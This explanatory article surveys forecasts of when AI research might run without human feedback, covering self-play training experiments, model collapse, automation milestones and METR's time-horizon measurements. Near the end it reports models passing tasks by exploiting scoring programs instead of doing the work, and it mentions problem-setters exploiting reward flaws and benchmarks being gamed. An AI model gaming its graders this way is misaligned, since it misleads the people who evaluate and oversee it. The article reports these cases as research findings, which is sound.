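# How long until AI systems improve without human feedback, and why the forecasts disagree so widely

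## What does it mean for AI to improve without human feedback?

Improvement without human feedback means that artificial intelligence (AI) systems would keep getting more capable after people stopped supplying the judgements, research ideas and corrections that drive progress now. Researchers discuss it under several names, such as recursive self-improvement, the automation of AI research and the intelligence explosion. Estimates of when it will happen range from about a year to centuries, partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they are predicting different events.

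Engineers mostly use "human feedback" to mean the ratings people give a model's answers during training. In a wider sense, the term covers any human judgement that steers an AI system's improvement, including the choice of which research to pursue. Forecasters need the wider sense because a company can stop using human raters in training and still depend on people for nearly everything else.

### Where people enter

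A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report largely from Google DeepMind, describes the usual stages of training, which sets these values. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast amount of human writing. Several rounds of fine-tuning follow. Some use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. After that, the parameters stay fixed. Over the past year, the fine-tuning stages have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more.

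People are involved at every stage of developing an AI system. They wrote most of the text it learns from. They rate its answers, or write model answers for it to imitate. When a program, usually called a grader, scores the answers, people designed the tasks and wrote the grader. Researchers propose changes to the network and the training method, choose the few worth an expensive experiment, and interpret the results. Managers decide which model to train, on how much hardware, and when to stop. All of this depends on an industry that makes chips, builds data centres, generates electricity and raises the money.

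Research alone involves many tasks. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, divided the research workflow of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and its staff rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far they think current AI automates it. If an AI system did fifty of those tasks perfectly, people would still be steering the rest. AI already does some of the work, though. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies.

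### Four events under one name

People define an AI system "improving on its own" in at least four ways. The definitions differ in which of these human contributions has to disappear, and each refers to a different event.

1. Training without human judgement: the signal of success comes from a program, a game, a proof checker or another model, and no person scores the system's attempts.
2. Full automation of AI research: AI systems do all the research work on their successors, including the choice of what to try next.
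3. Self-sustaining improvement: AI systems improve AI systems, the improved systems make the next improvements, and the process keeps its pace or accelerates without growing human effort or computing power.
4. Independence from human industry: AI systems also run the mines, chip factories, power stations and data centres on which they depend.

Suppose a company trains a coding model on ten thousand programming problems, each with a set of automatic tests. The model writes a solution, and a program runs the tests. The solution scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make solutions that score 1 more likely. This cycle can run millions of times, and the model gets better at programming without anyone reading or judging its solutions.

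It still meets none of the other three descriptions. The company has not automated its research, because people chose the problems, and therefore what the model would get better at, and wrote the tests that decide what counts as a correct program. Once the model passes nearly all the tests, the scores no longer separate good attempts from bad ones, and progress stalls until someone supplies harder problems. The improvement does not sustain itself either, since a model that programs better does nothing for the next training run unless somebody uses it to work on the training process. And the training takes place in a data centre that people built and power.

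DeepMind's AlphaZero is a real system that had the same profile years ago. It reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go by learning from games against itself. Genewein and colleagues point out that its design was fixed, and they also cite it as a case in which repeated self-training levels off.

The events in the numbered list need not happen in that order. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things that people often treat as one. It defines AI research as automatable when AI can make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. It defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems alone are enough to speed up progress, without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power for training. This is a stricter test than keeping a steady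 pace. A company could automate all its research and still see no acceleration, because each new idea was harder to find than the last.

AI progress can also meet the definition while people are still involved, because the definition holds human labour constant rather than setting it to zero. A laboratory with the same staff and hardware would qualify if its AI tools made each year's progress faster than the last, even if people still made every important decision. Cunningham and colleagues also note that a company may keep people in research after machines could replace them, because adoption is slow or the law requires it. The date when AI *could* do the work is therefore the same as or earlier than the date when it *does*.

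Independence from human industry is also distinct from the other kinds of independence. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss self-sufficient AI, meaning systems that could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee, a journalist, thinks it might never happen. Their criterion is survival and reproduction, so a self-sufficient population of machines might copy the same model forever without improving it. A highly capable automated laboratory, meanwhile, might depend completely on chip factories staffed by humans. Someone who expects robots to develop slowly can therefore consistently predict that automated research will come early and self-sufficiency very late.

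Everyday talk of "timelines" makes this even less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things that people may be counting down to, including a system with some particular capability, an effect in the physical world, the moment when humans are functionally out of the loop in AI research, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Two people who name different years may be predicting different events rather than disagreeing.

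### Good's argument

The modern form of the idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

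B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because people already have an easier way to produce human brains. Good conceded that a machine of only ordinary human ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that, if engineers could build one at all, they could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. His reply depends on the assumption that going beyond human ability would add relatively little cost, for which he offered no evidence.

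Good expected an instructor to teach the first ultraintelligent machine by positive and negative reinforcement, much as one teaches a child. He expected the best intellectual work before its arrival to come from people and machines working closely together. In his account, human feedback stops playing a part only after that machine exists.

The weak step in Good's argument is the one from "better machines" to "explosion". Suppose each machine designs a better successor, but the gains in ability halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The machines keep improving, as the argument requires, yet none is ever more than about 22% better than the first. An explosion requires the gains to hold up or the generations to come faster and faster. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied a premise of this kind, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always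 bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham and colleagues similarly reply to Good that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if a shortage of human labour, computing power or data holds the loop back. Whether the gains hold up is an empirical question that a definition of ultraintelligence can't settle.

### Weak loops and autonomous ones

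Writers since Good have kept coining terms. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) compared the wording of more than two dozen publications and found that most terms appear only once. Genewein and colleagues draw the most useful distinction for reading forecasts, between weak, non-autonomous loops and fully autonomous self-improvement.

Weak loops arguably exist already. Programs search for better network designs and tune training settings, AI helps engineers lay out chips, and language models write research code. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has found new algorithms, a language model proposes programs and an automatic search keeps the ones that score best. People still choose the problem, define the score and decide what to do with the result. In the autonomous case, AI systems would do those things too, across a wide range of capabilities and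 over many rounds. Genewein and colleagues reserve the most dramatic possibilities for this case, including hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows. Mathematically, such a curve reaches infinity in finite time. In finite natural systems, friction typically slows the growth into an S-shaped curve long before that, and nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research.

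A loop of either kind can run through code, but Genewein and colleagues describe two other routes, data and cooperation. In the first, a model's proofs, tools and solved problems become training material for its successor. In the second, agents specialise and put the resources they save into further specialisation. The imaginary coding model and AlphaZero both improve through data while their design stays the same.

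They consider evaluation one of the most likely practical barriers to autonomy. A self-improvement loop may stall or degenerate if reliable feedback does not keep pace with the systems it is used to evaluate, and how to ensure that it does is an open problem.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar division in one of the passages that Cunningham collected. Clark's "prosaic" version of recursive self-improvement is a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories, and his "maximalist" version is a system clever enough to design its own successor autonomously. People who use different definitions can agree on what is happening inside the laboratories and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

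### How to read a timeline forecast

A careful forecast of any of these events is a probability distribution over dates. It gives, for each future year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. The median is the date when this probability reaches 50%, and an 80% interval runs from the date when it reaches 10% to the date when it reaches 90%. The right tail is the probability assigned to very late dates. Some forecasters also assign a probability to the event never happening, and if that is more than 50%, there is no median. Others give a median that assumes the event will happen, which makes the date earlier.

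Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, which puts his median no later than the end of 2000. The miss counts against him, but less than it may seem, because he could have put almost half of his probability on later dates. He didn't indicate how he would distribute that probability, so nobody can work out how surprised he should have been that the machine hadn't arrived by 2010 or by 2026.

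Two forecasters, A and B, might both give a median of six years from today, while A's 80% interval runs from four years to nine and B's from two years to two hundred. B gives a higher probability than A to arrival within two years, and a much higher one to a wait of at least a century. B's average waiting time is at least twenty years, because the 10% chance of waiting more than two hundred years adds that much by itself. A government that wanted to know whether a law drafted for the next decade would come in time should act differently on the two forecasts, but they would look identical in a table of medians.

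Forecasts in this field tend to look like B's because rapid growth makes them very uncertain. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. Multiplied together and rounded down, these rates give a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". They warn that such growth widens the margins of uncertainty so quickly that a mean or median may not be very informative for decisions.

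Suppose, for illustration, that some milestone needs a million times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the milestone arrives in six years. If spending stops rising but algorithms and hardware keep improving at their current rates, it takes a little over nine. If algorithms stop improving as well, it takes 34 years, and if hardware improvement also slows to 10% a year, about 145. Faster growth would change the date much less. At a hundredfold a year, ten times the estimated rate, the milestone would arrive in three years instead of six.

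## How far can AI systems be trained without human judgement?

Training without human judgement is the narrowest of the four events, and it already happens wherever a program can check whether an answer is right. Developers reached this point by removing human contributions to the training signal one at a time.

### From human ratings to automatic checks

In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, people write good answers and the training algorithm pushes the model to imitate them. This takes a lot of expert time, because each example needs a question, a worked solution and a final answer.

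Judging an answer is usually quicker than writing one, but a model makes far more attempts during reinforcement learning than people could rate. Engineers therefore collect a sample of ratings and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rating a person would give. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model rates highly. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that ratings can be very expensive to collect and may offer few useful signals in areas where models already outperform people. A reward model also only approximates human judgement. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) write in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, that when a model is trained too hard against such an approximation, the true quality of its answers peaks and then falls.

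A language model can do the rating instead. Developers write down what a good answer looks like, and the model scores answers against that description. These automated judges agree with people about 80% of the time, according to Chen and colleagues, but they tend to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position on the list and their own answers. Human judgement still enters through the written criteria and the human text that the judge learned from. Developers of the most capable models have a further problem, because no stronger model exists to judge theirs.

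Checkable rewards, such as the automatic tests in the earlier example of a coding model, need neither raters nor judges. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with a stored one. Nobody has to write out the reasoning, because the model produces its own, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. But people still have to supply the problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared their system with ten models whose developers had each used between 2,000 and 484,000 curated problems. They doubt that people can keep producing enough good problems as models improve.

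### Why self-play worked in Go

By 2017, DeepMind had already trained a Go program without human examples or human-written problems. The first AlphaGo learned from human games and from games against itself (*Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models*, 2026). AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, used no human games and started from random play. At each position, a search explored possible continuations, guided by its neural network's estimates of which moves were good and who was likely to win. The search usually found better moves than the network would have picked on its own. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, which made the next search stronger.

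This worked because the rules of Go are fixed and complete. They determine which moves are legal, so a computer can play millions of games quickly without interacting with the outside world. They also determine who has won, so every game gives the program a correct result to learn from. Because the program plays against itself, its opponent improves as it does, and nobody has to write harder exercises. People still supplied the rules, designed the network and chose Go.

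Most uses of language have no list of permitted moves and no final score. A model that practised writing legal memos without human feedback, for example, would have no reliable way to tell which were good.

### Language models that set their own problems

Zhao and colleagues tried to recreate the conditions of a board game with computer programs. In their system, one language model plays two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input for it, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. As the solver, it tries to work out the missing part: the output of a given program, an input that would lead to a given output, or a program that fits a set of examples. The interpreter then checks the answer.

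The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds over several attempts. If the solver always succeeds or always fails, the proposer earns nothing, because there is little to learn from such a problem. Otherwise it earns one minus the success rate, so a problem the solver gets right one time in ten earns 0.9. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

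The researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family and tested it on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in coding and mathematics. Training raised its average score from 40.2 to 50.4. The best of the ten comparison models, trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6. The model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Three of the models trained on curated mathematics problems still scored higher in mathematics, between 41.6 and 45.8.

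The gains depended heavily on the starting model. A 3-billion-parameter version gained 5.7 points, and a 14-billion-parameter version gained 13.2. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-made problems.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed the interpreter too. It starts with two copies of a base model, which has only been pretrained, and trains them in turn. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions. The other, the Solver, answers each question ten times, and its most common answer is treated as correct, whether or not it is. The Challenger gets the highest reward when half of the Solver's answers match that answer, a sign that the question is neither too easy nor too hard. The Solver then trains on the questions where three to seven of its ten answers matched.

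The average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 42.6 to either 49.1 or 49.9 over three rounds (the paper's tables differ), then fell sharply in the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round.

The official answers had been getting worse all along. Huang and colleagues checked samples against answers from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and found that 79% were right in the first round but only 63% in the third. But wrong answers can't fully explain the decline in performance, because in a separate check the smallest model began to decline when about 71% of its official answers were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when fewer than half of its answers were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data is also harmful in itself.

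Both systems started with human input, despite the "zero" in their names. People chose the domain and supplied base models that had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code. Zhao and colleagues also used a human-written interpreter, designed three types of problem, and filtered out programs with errors, risky commands or unpredictable outputs. Huang and colleagues told the Challenger to write competition mathematics problems, for which separate attempts can agree on an exact answer. They also penalised repetitive questions, and without that penalty the 4-billion-parameter model scored 3.3 points lower in mathematics. Because the loop's own rewards measured only agreement, the researchers needed benchmarks with known answers to see that the Solver's performance had passed its peak.

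### Why the loops stall

Much of the 2026 work on self-play tries to explain why self-play loops stop improving. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated the reward from the filter that decides which self-made problems enter training, two ingredients that earlier work had tended to mix. The filter admitted a program only if it ran without errors and gave the same output twice. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the outputs of programs, which it initially did with about 14% accuracy.

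| Solver's reward | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the interpreter's answer | 71% | below 1% |
| Agreeing with its own other attempts | 67% | below 1% |

The model could reward itself merely for agreement and still learn almost as much, as long as the filter was on. Without the filter, the training data filled up with programs whose output varied from one run to the next, so even the interpreter's answers didn't help. People designed the filter, so the experiment still relied on a human contribution, though in a different place.

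Pu and colleagues also let some faulty programs through the filter, using the version in which the model rewards itself for agreement. When 20% of the faulty programs got through, accuracy was still 65%, but at 40% it was 0.4%. The gap between how often the model's attempts agreed and how often they were right was a much earlier warning sign. It jumped from 0.16 to 0.44 when only 5% got through, while accuracy on the test problems barely moved.

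Learning also stopped when the filter was perfect. With the interpreter's answers as the reward, progress was fast for about 160 training steps, then slower until it ended at about step 440. Late in the run that rewarded agreement, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs qualified for training. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside. They tested only one small model for at most 700 steps, so a larger one might improve further before stalling.

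Other researchers give different reasons for the stalling. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes it to questions that look new but exercise the same underlying skills. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work that attributes it to a problem-setter exploiting flaws in its reward.

The most general explanation comes from Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They argue that setting, solving and checking problems all draw on the same pretrained model, so a closed loop never adds information from outside. They say such loops can still improve for a while because a model with limited computing power can't use everything implicit in what it has learned. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product is very hard. A model can likewise set problems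 that it can check but can't yet solve, and learn by solving them. This works only while the problems are neither trivial nor hopeless for the model.

Liu and colleagues conclude that lasting improvement needs a model that grows and a supply of information from outside. A system could get that information by searching for new documents or interacting with a simulated world, so it doesn't have to come from human judgement.

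### Judging better than generating

When a model has nothing but its own judgement to go on, it can improve only if it judges answers better than it generates them. Song and colleagues turned this idea into a quantity that they could measure. A model generates many answers, scores them itself, discards those with low scores and trains on the rest. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers:

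gap = J(kept answers) − J(all answers)

where J is the average score according to the true answers. Suppose that a model is right 60% of the time, and that as a judge it keeps 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 54 right ones and 20 wrong ones. About 73% of the kept answers are right, so the gap is 13 percentage points. If it kept right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, and training on the kept answers would not make it more accurate.

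Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of models with up to 72 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no gap under nearly any method of judging. Larger models had one, and it grew, as a share of the room left for improvement, with the computing power used in pretraining. On trivia questions, every model they reported had a gap of less than one point, since a model that doesn't know a fact has little to judge its answer by. The Sudoku result was more surprising, because a completed grid is easy to check, yet only the largest models could use this to improve. One 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of small puzzles, and about 26% of the answers it kept after checking them were right.

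When the researchers repeated the cycle on school-level mathematics problems, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast in models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models' answers also became less varied. Their first attempts were right more often, but they were less likely to find the right answer at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to identify rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones.

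These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current systems may well start with larger gaps. When one model judged another's answers, stronger judges produced larger gaps, but stronger generators produced smaller ones because their mistakes were harder to spot. This pattern is more likely to hold for newer models than the size of the gaps. A judge that doesn't improve will therefore become less useful as the model it judges gets better. A proof checker doesn't have this problem, because it rejects a false step no matter how capable the system that wrote it.

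Later work has found similar trouble with models that reward themselves. Pu and colleagues list *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), by Shafayat and colleagues, among the papers that report pervasive instability. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment called Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without any outside check. The models changed their work less and less, with one measure of change falling 55%. A single outside check in the third round made the changes larger again.

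### Does self-generated data ruin a model?

The loss of variety that Song and colleagues measured is a mild form of a more general problem called model collapse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare parts of what they had learned and eventually degenerate. For example, if a fact appears in one of every thousand texts, a sample of a thousand texts has about a 37% chance of not containing it. A model trained only on a sample without the fact can't learn it or pass it on to later models, which lose more facts in the same way.

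One reply is that developers don't have to follow this procedure. They can mix in human data, discard bad output or check answers against something outside the model. Chen and colleagues, who review both sides, accept that a completely closed loop degrades but point out that no practical system has to be completely closed. They add that nobody has established how little outside information is enough. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome a shortage of good human data relatively smoothly by training on data that models generate by acting in simulations and in the real world.

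I think the reply weakens the claim that training a model on data it generated must ruin the model, but it doesn't show that a model will keep improving if its training loop has good checks.

Chen and colleagues cite a case in which a model's accuracy on coding tasks rose and then collapsed, sometimes to near zero, although its pass-or-fail reward was reliable throughout. A good checker seems necessary for long-run improvement, but it isn't sufficient.

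### Programs that improve programs

Some systems improve without changing a model's parameters. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's automatic search for better programs, is the most important example here because some of its results were used in AI development. Chen and colleagues list faster code for matrix multiplication (the main operation in neural networks), better scheduling in Google's data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips. Other researchers have since used similar methods to look for new training algorithms for language models.

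The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent, a language model with tools that let it act. It rewrites its own code, meaning the software around the language model, such as its tools and instructions. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs aren't feasible for real software, so the Darwin version tests each change on a benchmark instead.

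Both systems can run for a long time without human judgement because a program scores every candidate. The score also limits them, as a fixed set of tests limits a coding model. Chen and colleagues expect any fixed benchmark to be gamed eventually, and they warn against crediting the model with gains that come from better search software. Models are not always good at improving that software. On one benchmark, instructions for reusable skills raised an agent's success rate by 16.2 points when people wrote them but made no measurable difference when language models did.

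### From checkable tasks to dates

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can replace human judgement by how reliable they are. Proof checkers come first, then tests and other ways of running code, then learned judges, and last a model's confidence in its own answers. They observe that self-improvement has been strongest where the signal is most reliable, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Their survey covers only published work, so it may miss what the leading companies have learned but not published.

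Researchers are trying to extend self-improvement to tasks without definite answers. *J-Zero* (2026), for example, trains a judge alongside the problem-setter and the solver, but describes this area as much less explored. Skills learned on checkable tasks may also carry over to other work. There is some evidence of transfer. The model that Zhao and colleagues trained on code got better at mathematics, and Huang and colleagues' mathematics training raised scores on general reasoning tests. But all of these tests have definite answers, so they can't show whether the training also improves judgement about which research is worth doing.

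That kind of judgement matters a great deal in AI research, because a system can keep getting better at answering a question that is no longer worth asking. Chen and colleagues divide it into evaluating a proposed direction and coming up with one. Researchers can test how well models evaluate proposals. In one benchmark, twelve models assessed 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had already scored for soundness, and all twelve judged the proposals too favourably. Chen and colleagues know of no comparable test for coming up with directions.

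A forecaster therefore has to estimate how much of AI research can be checked reliably with little time and computing power. Speeding up a piece of training code can be, because a test can show within minutes whether the new version is faster and gives the same results. Testing whether a new training method still helps in the largest models also gives a clear answer, but it may take weeks on thousands of chips, so an automated loop would get few attempts. Whether a research direction is worth a year of a laboratory's work may be impossible to check until the year is over. The experiments with checkable rewards support early dates if most progress comes from work like speeding up code, but they are compatible with dates decades later if progress depends mainly on large trials and the choice of direction.

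## What could be measured to show that the point is near?

Forecasters differ on what counts as AI systems doing AI research without people, so no single observation would show that this point is near. Several of their definitions rest on experiments that no company will run. Forecasters instead measure things such as how long a task AI can complete or how much it speeds up the people who use it, and then argue about what the results imply.

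### Milestones that nobody can test directly

Older milestones for AI were tests, such as winning at chess or passing for a person in conversation. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* recounts that when a computer passed one, people usually decided that the test had never required intelligence. Forecasters of AI research automation try to avoid this problem by defining milestones in terms of work. They ask what would happen to a company's research if the company lost its people, or its AI.

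The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical forecast of AI progress, uses two such milestones. The first is an automated coder, which can do all of an AI company's coding alone, on 5% of the company's computing power, as fast as the human coders could without AI. A company with such a system would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which can also choose and interpret experiments as well as a team in which everyone matched the company's best researcher.

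The group's earlier coding milestone, the superhuman coder in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, was much more demanding. It required the company to be able to run thirty times as many agents as it had research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than the best engineer.

Ajeya Cotra, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, defines milestones for AI research as a whole. At "adequacy", AI systems can make at least some progress without people. At "parity", a company would lose more progress by giving up its AI than by dismissing its people. At "supremacy", dismissing the people would speed up the work. Farming hasn't reached even adequacy, because harvests would fall to zero without people, even though taking away the machines would probably cut them by well over 90%.

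Suppose a laboratory makes 100 units of progress a year with people and AI together, 40 with people alone, and 30 with AI alone. It has passed adequacy but not parity. Better models then raise the combined output to 120 and the AI-only output to 45. The laboratory has now reached parity, although dismissing all its staff would still cut its progress by more than 60%.

"Full automation" is a stricter standard, and people set it at different levels. Cotra has used the term for the point at which firing all technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%. Ryan Greenblatt uses about 5% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Cotra warns that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

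All these milestones depend on what would happen if a company dismissed its researchers or switched off its AI, and no company will do either to find out where it stands. AI systems could even reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because nobody would hand research over to systems that could barely do it. Cotra doubts that they have reached it yet, but wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that they had.

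AI companies' safety policies set thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic has asked whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, and its policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that OpenAI, in its first policy in 2023, warned of a model that "improves itself" and can then make further improvements. OpenAI's April 2025 version is more concrete. It lists either a research agent better than human scientists or a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

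| Milestone | What an observer would have to see | Could an outsider see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI making some research progress with nobody involved | No, unless a company tried it |
| Automated coder | Coding going as fast with AI alone as with people alone | No, only estimate it |
| Parity | Research slowing more without AI than without people | No, only estimate it |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI choosing experiments as well as the best researcher | Only with access to a company's research records |
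| Entry-level researcher (Anthropic) | AI taking over a junior researcher's whole job | Partly, by giving released models similar work |
| Fivefold speed (OpenAI, 2025) | A new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the 2024 time | Partly, from the models the company releases |

Thresholds based on speed are the easiest to observe because they can be measured without dismissing any staff, but they are still open to dispute. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (R&D is research and development, and RSI is recursive self-improvement) quotes Cotra as saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed her "dramatic acceleration" threshold already, based on METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, promised a report on where the company stands against its own policy, according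 to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Time horizon

Forecasters use the time horizon more than any other measure. To calculate it, METR starts with a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do them. The length of a task is the average time taken by those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. In March 2026 the set contained about 230 tasks in about 80 families, according to METR (2026).

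METR next fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. The formula amounts to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. Take a model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 1. Its predicted success rate is 80% on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour.

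A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it doesn't have an even chance on every four-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

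The human times also need careful interpretation, because the professionals come to each task without any background, like a new employee on the first day. Someone who knew the project would probably be faster. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project believes that more skilled people set the times for the longer tasks, which would distort the scale. He also points out that a model can get better at some tasks and still receive a shorter horizon, because one curve has to fit tasks of every length. He doubts that either problem matters much in practice.

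The type of task matters far more. Greenblatt estimated in early 2026 that the 50% horizon was about twenty times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's tasks. On such work, an agent can write its own tests, run them, and fix whatever fails, so it can usually recover from its mistakes. He thought the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was a half to a third as long as on METR's set. A model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore have a horizon of about 200 hours on easily checked software and three to five hours on the work that matters most for automating research.

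Forecasters also disagree about how long the horizon must be. Kokotajlo does not know whether an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one month or a hundred years.

METR's current tasks are now too easy to measure the strongest models reliably. METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, so it needs tasks that the model often fails. Once a model passes nearly everything, a few results on the longest tasks can move the estimate by many hours. In February 2026 Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, said the organisation was "increasingly nervous" about its measurements, referring to the very wide range of possible values for Claude Opus 4.6, as Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

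Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to write them and pay people to spend weeks on each one. Kokotajlo worried in 2025 that METR would have more or less given up by 2027, which would leave forecasters unable to tell steady growth from a sudden acceleration.

Cheating makes the problem worse. A model sometimes passes a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the researchers scored such attempts. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if they counted the attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). A third treatment gave 71 hours.

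The low figure may understate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while the high figure includes credit for work it didn't do. The two figures differ by a factor of 24, so the evaluation can't show whether the model was ahead of or behind the previous trend.

METR returned to the problem in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper's full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

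### Capabilities indices

A capabilities index avoids dependence on a single set of tasks by combining many benchmarks. Averaging the scores wouldn't work, because developers test different models on different benchmarks, and a score of 60% is impressive on a hard one but poor on an easy one. Epoch AI instead uses a method similar to one that examiners use to compare students who have taken different papers. In its simplest form, the method assumes that

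expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same benchmark become comparable through other models that took both.

The zero and the size of a point are conventions, as they are for temperature in Celsius, because the formula can give the same predictions with a different zero or point size. If Epoch added 50 to every ability and every difficulty, C − D would stay the same, and so would every predicted score. If it doubled all the abilities and difficulties and halved every a, the predicted scores would also stay the same.

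Neither of these changes affects comparisons of speed. If a model family gains 10 points one year and 20 the next, it gains twice as much in the second year whatever the size of a point. But these comparisons depend on a point meaning the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom. A different curve could fit the scores about as well as the formula does but stretch the top of the scale, which would make steady progress look like acceleration. The index also doesn't link points to the ability to do research. Ten more points might take a model from fixing bugs to designing experiments, or only from hard competition math problems to harder ones.

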